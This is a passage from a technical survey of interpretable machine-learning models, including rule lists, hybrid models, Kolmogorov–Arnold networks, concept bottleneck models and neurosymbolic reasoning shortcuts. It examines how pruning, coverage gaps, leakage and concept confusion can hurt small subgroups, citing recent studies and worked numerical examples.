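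When training stops making progress, the program deletes conditions with small weights and tries others. At first it favours features that are strongly associated with the outcome across the whole dataset, and later it takes account of how useful each feature has been. A condition that matters only to a small group has little effect on the average loss, so it could be among the first deleted. Carrow and colleagues did not test this. They found that their network ranked cases about as well as XGBoost across 22 datasets with only about 1,000 parameters, but the main paper has no results by subgroup.

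The network can output an explanation of each prediction as a list of conditions that the case meets. For one Californian neighbourhood, the list included a median income between 5.349 and 6.091 and a population of at most 656. The explanations had 14.8 conditions on average. They do not include the number of training cases that met the same conditions, which would help a reader recognise a prediction based on very few examples.

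Converting the weights of such a network into definite rules may also change its answers. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) compares two ways to compute "and". Some networks multiply the inputs, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.42, which rounds to false. But both inputs round to true, so the corresponding rule gives true. Bizzaro and Daniele instead use the smaller input for "and", which is 0.6 here, and the larger input for "or". With these operations, rounding the inputs gives the same answer as rounding the result.

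On 12 datasets, an earlier network that multiplied its inputs had an average F1 score of 0.87, which fell to 0.84 after conversion to rules, while Bizzaro and Daniele's method averaged 0.85 both before and after. F1 combines the share of an outcome's cases that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that outcome that are correct. Bizzaro and Daniele's method did worse than an ordinary network on the two datasets with the most possible outcomes, scoring 0.69 against 0.82 on one and 0.77 against 0.93 on the other.

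Exact conversion matters for auditing because an inexact one could change predictions mostly for people in one group. If the conversion is exact, testing the rules also tests the network. Bizzaro and Daniele weight every outcome equally in their scores, however rare, so neglecting a rare outcome lowers the score more than it would lower ordinary accuracy. But they do not report results for groups defined by the inputs.

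### Replacing the default with a black box

A hybrid model keeps the rules but sends everyone they do not cover to a black box. This could help a small group with no rule of its own, because a flexible model can make different predictions for that group than for other people.

But it helps only if no rule covers the group by mistake. Suppose a hybrid model has a rule that predicts default for anyone with a high card balance. The rule will wrongly cover the shopkeepers described earlier, so they will never reach the black box. The builder would need another rule to exclude them, and there may be too few of them to justify one.

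Hybrid models also divide people into those who get a readable decision and those who do not. The recidivism example in the first section came from a hybrid model with three rules:

1. If the person has no prior crimes and is 30 or over, predict no reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior crimes and is 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior crimes and is 30 or over, predict no reoffending.

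A random forest handles everyone else. Since every rule includes an age condition, nobody under 24 can get a readable decision.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured such differences between groups. They define a group's coverage as the share of its members whom the rules handle. Their measure of inequality, interpretability coverage disparity, is

highest coverage of any group − lowest coverage of any group.

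If the rules handle 80% of white defendants, 60% of Black defendants and 70% of others, the disparity is 0.20, or 20 percentage points. It would be 1 if the rules handled everyone in one group and nobody in another.

The researchers tested four methods. Two, HyRS and CRL, search for good rules by trial and error. The other two extend CORELS and search systematically, one choosing the rules before the black box is trained and the other afterwards. The black box was always a random forest. The data were 7,214 records from COMPAS, 48,842 from the Adult census dataset and 208,358 from an American employment survey. The researchers defined the groups by age, gender and race.

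For each method, they used ten settings to vary how many people the rules handled. They trained 1,001 models with each setting, nearly all on random resamples of the training data. Among models with similar overall coverage, they kept those whose training accuracy was within 1% of a reference model's. These models are an approximate sample of the Rashomon set discussed earlier.

Large disparities appeared in nearly every combination of method, dataset and attribute, and several were close to 1.0. With HyRS on COMPAS, Black defendants generally had lower coverage than other groups. Disparities were usually largest when the rules handled between 25% and 75% of people. This is partly expected, because groups can't differ much when a model sends nearly everyone to the same component. But hybrid models are most useful in this middle range, where both components handle many people.

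A coverage disparity is a difference in the share of each group's decisions that an auditor can check by reading the rules, not a difference in accuracy. If the black box is more accurate than the rules, the group with lower coverage may get better predictions, though its members cannot see the reasons for them.

### Arbitrary assignment and a limit on disparity

Even two equally accurate hybrid models can treat the same person differently. One may use a rule and the other the black box. Jabbar Zare and colleagues calculate how arbitrary this is from the share *f* of models in which a rule handles the person:

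arbitrariness = 1 − 2 × |*f* − ½|

If all the models use a rule, or none do, the result is 0. It is 0.2 if nine in ten do and 1 if half do. Arbitrariness was also highest when the rules handled an intermediate share of people. Whether many people got a readable decision then depended on which of several equally good models the builder happened to choose.

The researchers then changed the two methods based on CORELS to reject any list with a coverage disparity above a chosen limit. With a limit of five percentage points, disparities on held-out COMPAS records became much smaller and varied less between models. Accuracy hardly changed, and the lists needed at most slightly more rules. Results were similar on the other two datasets, so much of the disparity was avoidable.

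The limit often reduced differences in the predictions too, although the researchers had not required this. In one test on COMPAS, they tightened the limit on disparity between men and women from 25 points to 5 and measured the share of reoffenders each model correctly identified. With one of the methods, the average difference between men and women in this share fell from about 25 points to about 18 among models whose rules handled most people. The improvements were smaller or less consistent in other settings.

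The limit had no clear effect on arbitrariness. Two versions of a model can each cover the same share of every group but cover different individuals. Arbitrariness is harder to reduce because it depends on a whole set of models, and training produces one at a time.

Equal coverage also does not guarantee that the rules work equally well for everyone. A program could meet the limit by giving more members of a poorly covered group a rule that suits them badly. The limit applies only to groups that the builder has listed, and the study used at most three categories for each attribute, combining rarer ones as "Other" if there were more. A racial group that made up 1% of the data could have no coverage without much affecting the figure for "Other". The study leaves combinations of attributes, such as older Black women, to future work.

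## Networks that reduce to equations

Some neural networks can be reduced after training to an equation such as *y* = 2 sin(1.5*x*₁) + 0.5*x*₁*x*₂. If the equation is short, a person can calculate any prediction by hand and see what each input does. But the same equation applies to everyone, so a group that differs from the rest needs its own term. That term can disappear during training or in the steps that turn the network into an equation.

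### Equation learners

In an ordinary neural network, every unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies the same simple function to the total. In an equation learner, different units apply different operations, such as sine, cosine and multiplication. Ipek (2026), in *Hardware-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Networks with the Exp-Minus-Log Operator*, summarises the design, which works roughly as follows:

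1. Each unit receives a weighted sum of the inputs. A multiplication unit receives two such sums.
2. The unit applies its operation.
3. The output is a weighted sum of the units' results.
4. During training, a penalty on the size of the weights pushes the less useful ones towards zero.
5. The terms that still have sizeable weights make up the equation.

For example, suppose a network has one sine unit, one cosine unit and one multiplication unit. After training, the sine unit receives 1.5*x*₁ and has an output weight of 2. The multiplication unit receives *x*₁ and *x*₂ and has an output weight of 0.5. The cosine unit has a weight of zero. The network then reduces to the equation above.

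The builder chooses which operations the network can use, so an operation needed to fit the data may be missing. Ipek adds that division and logarithms cause numerical trouble because both are undefined at zero.

The penalty on weights is hard on small groups. Suppose the outcome is 2 units higher for 3% of people, and a yes-or-no input identifies them. If *w* is the weight on that input and the rest of the equation stays fixed, training minimises

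0.03 × (2 − *w*)² + penalty × *w*.

With a penalty of 0.12, the best weight *w* is 0, so the equation does not account for the group. If the same 2 units applied to everyone, the penalty would reduce the weight only to 1.94.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

*KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a network that learns a curve for each connection. Its units only add up the values of the incoming curves. Its name comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which shows that addition and functions of one input are enough to build any continuous function on a bounded range. The functions in the theorem can be too jagged to learn, so the network uses smooth curves and allows more layers.

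A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) with one layer is an additive model, but a second layer lets it represent interactions. In the earlier example of an effect that reverses for 5% of cases, the outcome is *x* for the majority and −*x* for the minority. If *g* is 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, a KAN can add *x* and *g* to get *h*, then apply the curve *h*²/2 − 1 to get the right answer for everyone. A two-layer KAN can therefore represent the minority's pattern, which an additive model cannot.

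Liu, Wang and colleagues show how to extract an equation, using data they generated from *e* raised to the power sin(π*x*) + *y*²:

1. They start with two inputs, five hidden units and one output, which makes 15 curves.
2. They train the network with penalties that shrink unneeded curves.
3. A program prunes four of the hidden units, which leaves three curves.
4. The user replaces each curve with a standard function *f* that has a similar shape. The program fits the numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in *c* × *f*(*a* × input + *b*) + *d*.
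5. Further training adjusts these numbers.

The final network is small enough to write out:

| Connection | Function |
|---|---|
| *x* to the hidden unit | sin(3.14*x*) |
| *y* to the hidden unit | *y*² |
| Hidden unit to the output | exponential |

If *x* is 0.5 and *y* is 1, the first two functions both give 1. The hidden unit adds them to get 2, and the output is *e*², or about 7.39. The extracted equation matches the one that produced the data. Records about people rarely follow an exact equation, so the last two steps usually involve some approximation for that kind of data.

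### How pruning can remove a rare term

To decide what to prune, the program measures each curve's mean size, the average absolute value of its output over the training cases. It keeps a hidden unit only if at least one incoming curve and at least one outgoing curve have a mean size above a cut-off, which is 0.01 by default.

Suppose one hidden unit adds 2 to the prediction for 3% of cases and nothing for anyone else. Its outgoing curve has a mean size of 0.03 × 2 = 0.06. Another unit adds 0.1 for half the cases and subtracts 0.1 for the other half:

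| Term | Mean size | Increase in overall squared error if removed | Increase for the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 up or down for everyone | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 units for 3% of cases | 0.06 | 0.12 | 4.00 |

A cut-off of 0.08 would remove the rare term and keep the common one, although the rare term contributes twelve times as much to overall accuracy. Pruning by mean size can therefore favour common terms even more than training for average error does. The default cut-off would keep both terms but remove a 2-unit term that applied to 0.5% of cases or fewer.

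A rare term may also shrink before pruning starts. The KAN training program uses two penalties. One is proportional to the mean size of each curve, so it is small for a rare term and shrinks it no more than it would a common term. The other, called entropy, is lowest when a few curves account for nearly all the total size. It therefore tends to shrink curves with a small mean size, including those that matter only to a few people.

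Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, prune during training instead. Each connection or unit kept adds (log *n*)/*n* to the loss, where *n* is the number of training cases. A new hidden unit with one incoming and one outgoing connection adds three times this amount. If the unit corrects an error of 2 for a small group, it lowers the total loss when the group has at least 6 members out of 1,000, or 9 out of 100,000. The minimum share falls as the dataset grows, whereas the penalty in CORELS, the rule-list program described earlier, keeps it fixed. Training could still fail to find such a unit, and these figures ignore noise in the data.

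### How a standard function can smooth away a local bump

A learned curve can have a bump in a narrow range of values that few people have, and most standard functions have no such bump. Suppose a curve is a straight line except for a bump 2 units high that covers the middle 3% of people, and that the line's values have a variance of 4. The best-fitting straight line explains 97% of the curve's variation, but it is too low by 1.94 for that 3% and too high by 0.06 for everyone else.

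Someone who saw only the 97% figure would probably accept the replacement. Further training can move or stretch the chosen line but cannot add a bump to it. *KAN-SR* (2025) describes choosing functions in a similar way, by their mean squared error over a curve's input range, with an optional penalty for complexity.

Losing the bump is sometimes an improvement. A curve's shape in a sparse region depends on few cases, so the bump may be a chance pattern. It may also come from an error in the records, like the sharp drop in risk at the filled-in oxygen value in the intensive-care data. The conversion doesn't distinguish such errors from a real difference in a small group.

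Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, criticise replacing learned curves with formulas one at a time after training, because this ignores the effect on the rest of the network. The curves may also have shapes that no short formula fits. In one example, a standard KAN learned sin(*x*)/*x* accurately, but none of its curves came close to a short formula.

An alternative gives each connection both standard functions and a flexible curve during training, with a penalty for using more of them than necessary. A connection can keep the flexible curve where standard functions fit badly. This could preserve a local bump, but the result would no longer be a short equation.

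They also measure the share of a network's active curves that a short formula can approximate. This measure averages the mismatch over all cases that reach a curve, so a network can score 100% even if its formulas are wrong for a small group. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) instead tests each candidate function inside the whole network, retrains briefly and keeps the one with the lowest loss. This accounts for the other curves, but the loss is still an average.

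Older methods remain in use. *Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Finite Element Model Updating* (2026), which derives equations for elastic materials, describes pruning the network by score and then replacing each curve with a function from a fixed list.

A builder can check for lost terms by running the original network and the equation on the same people and looking for the groups whose predictions differ most. This check does not require the true outcomes. It can show where the conversion changed the model, but not which version is right.

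### Networks built from one operation

The choice of operations matters less if a single operation can produce all the others. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, found one that can, when combined with the number 1:

eml(*x*, *y*) = exp(*x*) − ln(*y*)

Here exp(*x*) is *e* raised to the power *x*, and ln is the natural logarithm. Repeated use of eml gives addition, multiplication, powers, sine and the other functions on a scientific calculator. For example, eml(*x*, 1) is exp(*x*), because ln(1) is 0. The logarithm takes three steps, shown here for *x* = 5:

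| Step | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *A* = eml(1, *x*) | *e* − ln(*x*) | 1.109 |
| *B* = eml(*A*, 1) | exp(*e* − ln(*x*)) | 3.031 |
| eml(1, *B*) | ln(*x*) | 1.609 |

A network of this kind is a tree whose nodes all compute eml. Each input to a node starts as a mixture of the number 1, the variable *x* and the result of the node below, with weights that add to 1. After ordinary training, a second stage pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, and the program then rounds them. Each input is now one of the three options, so the tree is an equation.

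Odrzywołek tested whether training could recover known equations in more than 1,000 runs from random starting weights. Training always succeeded with trees two levels deep. The success rate fell to about 25% at three or four levels and below 1% at five, and none of 448 attempts succeeded at six. When training started from slightly altered versions of the correct weights, it recovered them every time, even at five and six levels. The trees can therefore represent the deeper equations, but training from random weights rarely finds them.

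This could be a problem for small groups, because adding an exception to the common pattern usually requires a deeper tree. An exception often involves multiplying an input by group membership, and Odrzywołek's tree for multiplication has eight levels. However, the experiments used data that followed exact equations, so they do not show what happens with noisy records about people.

Ipek proposes using an ordinary network for most of the calculation and a small eml tree for the last stage. A person could then read the last stage, but not the features the ordinary network feeds into it. Ipek reports no experiments on this proposal.

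### Evidence on rare outcomes

*Are Kolmogorov Arnold Networks (KANs) Suitable for Imbalanced Data Classification?* (Yadav and Vijay, 2025, revised 2026) compared KANs with ordinary networks of about the same number of parameters on ten datasets. Each dataset had between 214 and 1,484 records, and the common outcome was 5 to 47 times as frequent as the rare one.

Their main score multiplies the share of rare cases a model finds by the share of common cases it finds, then takes the square root. A model that finds no rare cases scores zero. The averages in the 2026 version were:

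| Training data or method | KAN | Ordinary network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 28.6% | 49.5% | 60.1% |
| More weight on rare and difficult cases | 34.2% | 51.0% | 66.5% |
| Resampled data | 78.6% | 76.4% | 74.5% |

On the original data, the KAN scored zero on five datasets and the ordinary network on three. Resampling added artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones and removed some cases near the boundary between outcomes. The remaining difference between the two networks could easily be due to chance.

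Yadav and Vijay's explanation is that each section of a KAN's curve learns only from cases whose values fall within that section's range. If the range contains few rare cases, the curve stays nearly flat there. On one dataset, only two curves were active before resampling, and both simply rose. After resampling, four were active and had more complicated shapes.

This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Even on the original data, the KANs ranked a rare case above a common one 85.8% of the time, so a lower cut-off for predicting the rare outcome might have removed much of the problem. The KANs also trained at half the learning rate of the ordinary networks, and training stopped after five rounds without improvement, so some may have stopped too early.

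These results, like the earlier ones on decision trees, concern rare outcomes, not subgroups. If a small group has mostly common outcomes, resampling by outcome might reduce its share of the training data. The same local learning could make KANs unreliable for a group with unusual input values, but Yadav and Vijay did not test this.

### Fairness, medical images and ordinary accuracy

In *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026) trained KANs on applications to study computer science at the University of California, Irvine. A second network was used to predict, from each KAN prediction, whether the applicant had a low income or was the first in the family to attend college. The training program penalised the KAN when the second network was correct, and adjusted the penalty during training.

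They measured fairness by dividing the lower group's rate of positive predictions by the higher group's, so 100% means equal rates. These results use the training algorithm that they considered best balanced:

| Applications | Model | Accuracy | Ratio by income | Ratio by first-generation status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,442 | KAN | 74.6% | 89.2% | 90.9% |
| 4,442 | Ordinary network | 70.2% | 97.2% | 93.5% |
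| 26,243 | KAN | 82.5% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| 26,243 | Ordinary network | 77.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |

The KAN was more accurate on both datasets, but the ordinary network had more equal rates on the smaller one. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague attribute much of the KAN's success to the adjustable penalty, so the curves may have contributed little. A model can also have equal rates but unequal errors if it chooses the right applicants in one group and the wrong ones in the other.

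*KANEx* (Shailya, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) replaced only the last part of chest X-ray networks with a KAN and used its curves to make heat maps of the areas that supported each diagnosis. For one type of network, the heat maps' overlap with areas marked as abnormal rose from 0.067 to 0.079, where 1 is a perfect match. The curves receive their inputs from an unreadable image network, so reading them explains only the end of the calculation.

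*Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026) compared KANs with ordinary networks on twelve tabular datasets. The KANs were more accurate on nine, and their accuracy averaged 1.8 percentage points higher across all twelve. But on most tasks the KANs had roughly 16 times as many parameters, so the comparison does not show that curves are better than ordinary weights in networks of equal size.

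None of these studies compared subgroup errors before and after converting a network to an equation. The loss of rare terms follows from how pruning and replacement work, but these studies did not measure its size on real data.

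## Concept and logic layers with missing or wrong concepts

Rule lists and equations need inputs that people already understand, such as age or income. For images and sound, a builder can train a network to produce named properties, called concepts, which the model then uses to derive its answer. People can read only these intermediate results, as with the network that answered questions about coloured shapes. The model can fail on a small group if a concept that matters only to that group is missing from the list, or if a listed concept has come to mean something other than its name.

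### Concept bottleneck models

The simplest design is a concept bottleneck model, which has two parts, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, explains:

1. A concept encoder, which is a neural network, gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. For a photograph of a bird, one concept might be "black wings".
2. A label predictor computes the answer, such as the species, from these scores alone.

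The training images usually have labels for both the concepts and the answer, and the loss penalises mistakes in either. A user can overrule a concept score, which researchers call an intervention. If a radiologist sees bone spurs on an X-ray, for example, they can set that concept to 1 and the label predictor will recalculate the answer.

Suppose such a model looks for a lung disease using five listed signs. In 4% of patients, all of whom have had lung surgery, the disease instead produces a sixth sign that nobody listed. Half of these patients have the disease. An accurate encoder gives all of them the same five scores, so the label predictor must give them all the same answer. That answer is wrong for half the group, which adds only 2 percentage points to the overall error. As with a points score that lacks a necessary input, neither more data nor a different training goal would help.

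A concept list is complete if the image adds no information about the answer once the concepts are known. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists are usually incomplete, because concept labels are expensive and builders cannot foresee every concept they will need. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, warn that concepts defined from the majority of patients may serve minority patients less well. Neither paper measures how much error a missing concept causes in a subgroup.

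### Leakage

The label predictor may still get some information about the sixth sign. Concept scores are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so the encoder could score "enlarged heart" at 0.02 for patients without the sixth sign and 0.06 for patients with it. A reader would see no enlarged heart in either case, but a large weight on that score could turn the small difference into a different diagnosis. This is called leakage, meaning that a concept's score carries information that the concept itself does not. Some builders openly let extra information through by adding a side channel of unnamed numbers that bypasses the concepts.

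Leakage could therefore improve predictions for the surgical patients while hiding the reasons for those predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. In tests on bird photographs, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy when the list was short. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and interventions still improve its answers, and proposes encouraging benign leakage by also training the model on cases in which every concept has its true value.

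Doctors are unlikely to check every concept, though, and correcting only some of them can do harm. In the lung example, a doctor who confirms that the heart is normal and changes 0.06 to 0 erases the only trace of the sixth sign. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that correcting a concept can increase the loss by any amount, even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting the proposed conditions for benign leakage. In their experiments, incomplete concept lists were associated with more of this harm. Training on fully corrected cases did not reliably prevent it, but adding a penalty whenever one more correction raised the loss made harmful corrections much rarer and less severe.

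Verghese and colleagues define harm as a rise in the average loss over all cases. A correction that helps most patients therefore counts as safe even if it makes predictions worse for the 4%.

A builder can test for leakage by retraining the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes. Because the shuffled labels contain no information about the images or the answers, a model that relied only on the meaning of its concepts would do no better than chance, which is 10% for ten equally common kinds of image. Any higher accuracy comes from leakage. The test gives one figure for the whole model, so it does not show which patients' predictions depend on leakage.

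### Fewer concepts and less gender bias

Leakage can also reveal information that a builder wanted to exclude. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise 200 activities in 20,792 photographs of men and women. A language model proposed the concepts, mostly objects and places such as "kettle" and "whiteboard", and a second model scored how well each matched a photograph. Concepts like these should hide a person's face and clothing from the label predictor.

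The researchers measured bias amplification by testing how well a program could guess a person's gender from the activity the model predicted. They then tested the program on the true activity labels, with enough random errors added to make them as inaccurate as the model's predictions, and subtracted this second score from the first.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.10% | 8.68% |
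| Concept model with few non-zero weights | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Concept model using only the highest-scoring concepts in each image | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| Ordinary network, trained to hide gender | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Highest-scoring concepts, trained to hide gender | 42.69% | 6.29% |

Both kinds of concept model amplified bias less when they used fewer concepts, but they also became less accurate. With only the top 30 concepts in each image, accuracy fell to 37.5%. The tighter limit made the model both easier to read and less biased, whereas a simple tradeoff between readability and fairness would have made it more biased.

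This appears to have happened because gender leaked through many small scores. For one photograph of someone frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest, and without the small ones the model predicted "cooking" instead of "frying". The small scores therefore carried useful detail as well as information about gender.

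Tong and colleagues removed the concepts most closely linked to gender and retrained the model, but its bias did not fall. They suspect that the model had learned to leak information about gender through the remaining concepts. When they switched the concepts off without retraining, bias amplification fell by at most 0.5 points and accuracy fell by about 0.6 points.

A model could score well on bias amplification and still recognise activities less accurately for women, because the metric does not measure differences in error rates. The two groups were also about the same size, so the study is weak evidence about how sparser concepts affect a group that makes up 4% of the data.

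### When the right answer comes from the wrong concepts

A neurosymbolic model also predicts concepts, but it passes them to logical rules the builder wrote. Builders usually train it on final answers alone, because labelling every concept is expensive. Training then rewards any interpretation of the concepts that makes the rules produce the right answers. If that interpretation differs from the intended one, the model has learned a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) review this problem in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

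Their smallest example has two concepts, *c*₁ and *c*₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The label is *c*₁ XOR *c*₂, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| True *c*₁, *c*₂ | Correct label | Network's reading | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

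All the labels are right even though every concept is wrong, so neither more data nor an accuracy test would reveal the mistake. If the network reads both bits together, it can map each of the four combinations to either of the two with the same label. That gives 2⁴ = 16 readings that fit the data, of which 15 are shortcuts. If it reads each bit separately, only the shortcut in the table remains.

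A similar confusion could be dangerous on the road. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and its network confuses the two. The car still does the right thing every time, because either one means "stop". But if someone installs the same network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians, the ambulance could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and fail to stop.

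| In the scene | Network's reading | Car: correct and actual | Ambulance: correct | Ambulance: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The ambulance makes mistakes only when one of the two is present without the other, and one of these mistakes could kill someone. If such scenes are rare on emergency journeys, the ambulance's overall accuracy could still be high. A formal check that it always stops for pedestrians would also pass, because the check would use the network's own concept of a pedestrian.

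Models that learn their rules as well as their concepts can fail in more ways. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a model must tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data include every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model could score even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtract the second score from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1, which is not a possible answer. Labelling the concepts would not necessarily prevent this, because the concepts are already correct and the fault is in the learned rule.

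### Symmetries in the rules

The XOR and driving shortcuts are both possible because the rules are symmetric, giving the same answers when two concepts are swapped. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) make this idea precise for rules that restrict which meaning each network output can have. They count the assignments of meanings that satisfy all the rules. If only the intended assignment does, there is no shortcut.

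In one of their examples, four outputs stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The rules require the first and fourth outputs to add up to 3, and the second and third to add up to 3 as well. Eight assignments satisfy these rules, because the digits within each pair can swap places and so can the pairs. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two assignments, and also fixing the first as 0 leaves only the intended one.

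Takemura and colleagues prove that showing no two concepts can be swapped is necessary but not sufficient to rule out shortcuts. Suppose the only rules for a traffic light are that green comes before amber, amber before red, and red before green. Swapping any two colours breaks a rule, but a network could read green as amber, amber as red and red as green and still satisfy all three rules.

Takemura and colleagues provide a program that searches for every valid assignment, and another that adds rules until only the intended one remains. Each added rule removes at least one shortcut. The search is coNP-complete. Such problems are thought to have no method that is fast in every case, so large rule sets may be impractical to check. The builder must also be able to state the intended meaning of each output.

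### Conditions that rule shortcuts out

The number of possible shortcuts also depends on the training data. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, use a task in which a network sees pictures of two digits and learns only from their sum. The training data contain just four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three readings fit them:

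| Digit shown | Intended reading | First shortcut | Second shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Examples of 2 + 2 = 4 would rule out both shortcuts, which would give 6 and 8 instead. More generally, if the network reads each digit separately and the data include pairs of every digit with itself, addition allows no shortcut, because each digit gives a different sum when added to itself. For example, only 7 gives 14. Such pairs don't rule out shortcuts for XOR, because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0.

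A combination can therefore be the only evidence of what a concept means and still be rare enough for training to neglect it. Marconato and colleagues cite a bound by Wang and colleagues under which, for two-input tasks that pass this test, the hidden concept error can be on the order of the square root of the label error. A model that gets 1% of labels wrong could therefore get roughly 10% of concepts wrong.

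The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the data, the loss and which readings the network can learn. If these leave no shortcut that assigns a definite meaning to each case, then for most common logic layers, a model that fits the labels perfectly must have the right concepts. The proof assumes unlimited, error-free data, and that the true concepts are enough to determine every answer. A missing concept, like the sixth sign in the lung example, violates that last assumption.

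The rules can also make some concepts harder to learn even without a shortcut. Suppose the label is the larger of two digits. Even when all digits are equally common, the label is 9 for 19% of pairs and 0 for only 1%, so the network gets much more training in recognizing 9s than 0s.

### Remedies and their costs

Marconato and colleagues compare the main ways to prevent shortcuts:

| Remedy | How it helps | Cost or limit |
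|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | Penalises wrong concepts directly | Ruling out every shortcut may require labels for every combination, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have over a million |
| Label a few typical examples of each concept | Ties each concept to those examples | Images of the same concept must look similar to the network |
| Add rules | Removes symmetries | Needs expert knowledge, and some tasks, such as addition, have no rule to add |
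| Train on several tasks at once | Excludes readings that fit only one task | Needs labels for every task, and some pairs of tasks still share a shortcut |
| Make the network reconstruct its input | Prevents it from merging two concepts | Does not prevent swaps, and street scenes are hard to reconstruct |
| Process each object separately | Prevents confusion between objects | The builder must be able to separate the objects |

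Labelling concepts prevented all shortcuts in tests on digits and simple shapes. But none of the four remedies tried on a dataset of real driving scenes prevented every shortcut. Driving is closer to the situations where a shortcut would matter, so the successes on digits and shapes are weak evidence that these remedies would work in a hospital or a car.

Takemura and Inoue propose changing how the network connects to the rules. Many systems count a rule as satisfied when several concepts are each partly true. Theirs ties each network output to a single logical statement, so when a rule is broken, training corrects the output responsible. This reduced shortcuts on digit tasks, including one in which the training images of 6 had no labels. The network had to learn 6 from the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning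 anything about 6s if it never recognises a 9 in a rotated image.

When a builder cannot remove a shortcut, they may still be able to find the concepts it affects. A method called *bears* trains five to ten networks and encourages them to learn different meanings for the concepts. If the networks all fit the labels but disagree about pedestrians and red lights, the labels do not determine what those concepts mean. People can then save work by labelling only the doubtful concepts. Training several networks takes more compute than training one, and agreement between them does not prove that the concepts are right.

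### Catching a shortcut by inspection

Plotting a model's concepts can reveal a shortcut that its accuracy doesn't show. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, tested neurosymbolic models on telling whether a path connected two dots in an image. The network had to predict the positions of the dots and path pieces, and fixed rules then worked out whether the path connected the dots. The models and an ordinary network were each correct about 73% of the time.

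When the researchers drew the predicted dots and paths over the images, the two did not match. The network had built the same small path in the same place for every image, and gave its answer by switching a single dot on or off. The fixed rules were working correctly, but on dots and paths the network had made up. The accuracy figures could not have revealed this, and the same check would be impossible on an ordinary network, which has no predicted dots to draw.

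The models with the shortcut were also more vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to the images, which removed 97% to 99% of their accuracy, compared with 71% for the ordinary network. Richards and colleagues link this to the shortcut, but they had no neurosymbolic model without the shortcut for comparison. Their neurosymbolic models were also more vulnerable to such changes than ordinary networks when recognising leaves and spoken words, tasks where the researchers reported no shortcut.

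This shortcut was unusually easy to see because it looked the same in every image and people could check each concept's position by eye. Someone inspecting the driving network with confused concepts would have to compare those concepts with the scene, and would learn nothing from scenes with both a pedestrian and a red light, or with neither. A later section describes a harder test of inspection, using faults planted in radiotherapy networks.

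Richards and colleagues also compared groups of people directly, using recordings of single spoken words. Their neurosymbolic models predicted the sounds in each word and used rules to identify it. To save time, the rules considered only the *k* most likely ways to reach an answer. The last column shows the difference in accuracy between speakers from groups with more and less training data:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap between speakers, in percentage points |
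|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.2% | 6.5 |
| Neurosymbolic, *k* = 3 | 84.8% | 11.2 |
| Neurosymbolic, *k* = 10 | 85.5% | 7.5 |
| Neurosymbolic, *k* = 15 | 87.7% | 6.6 |
| Neurosymbolic, *k* = 20 | 87.3% | 2.6 |

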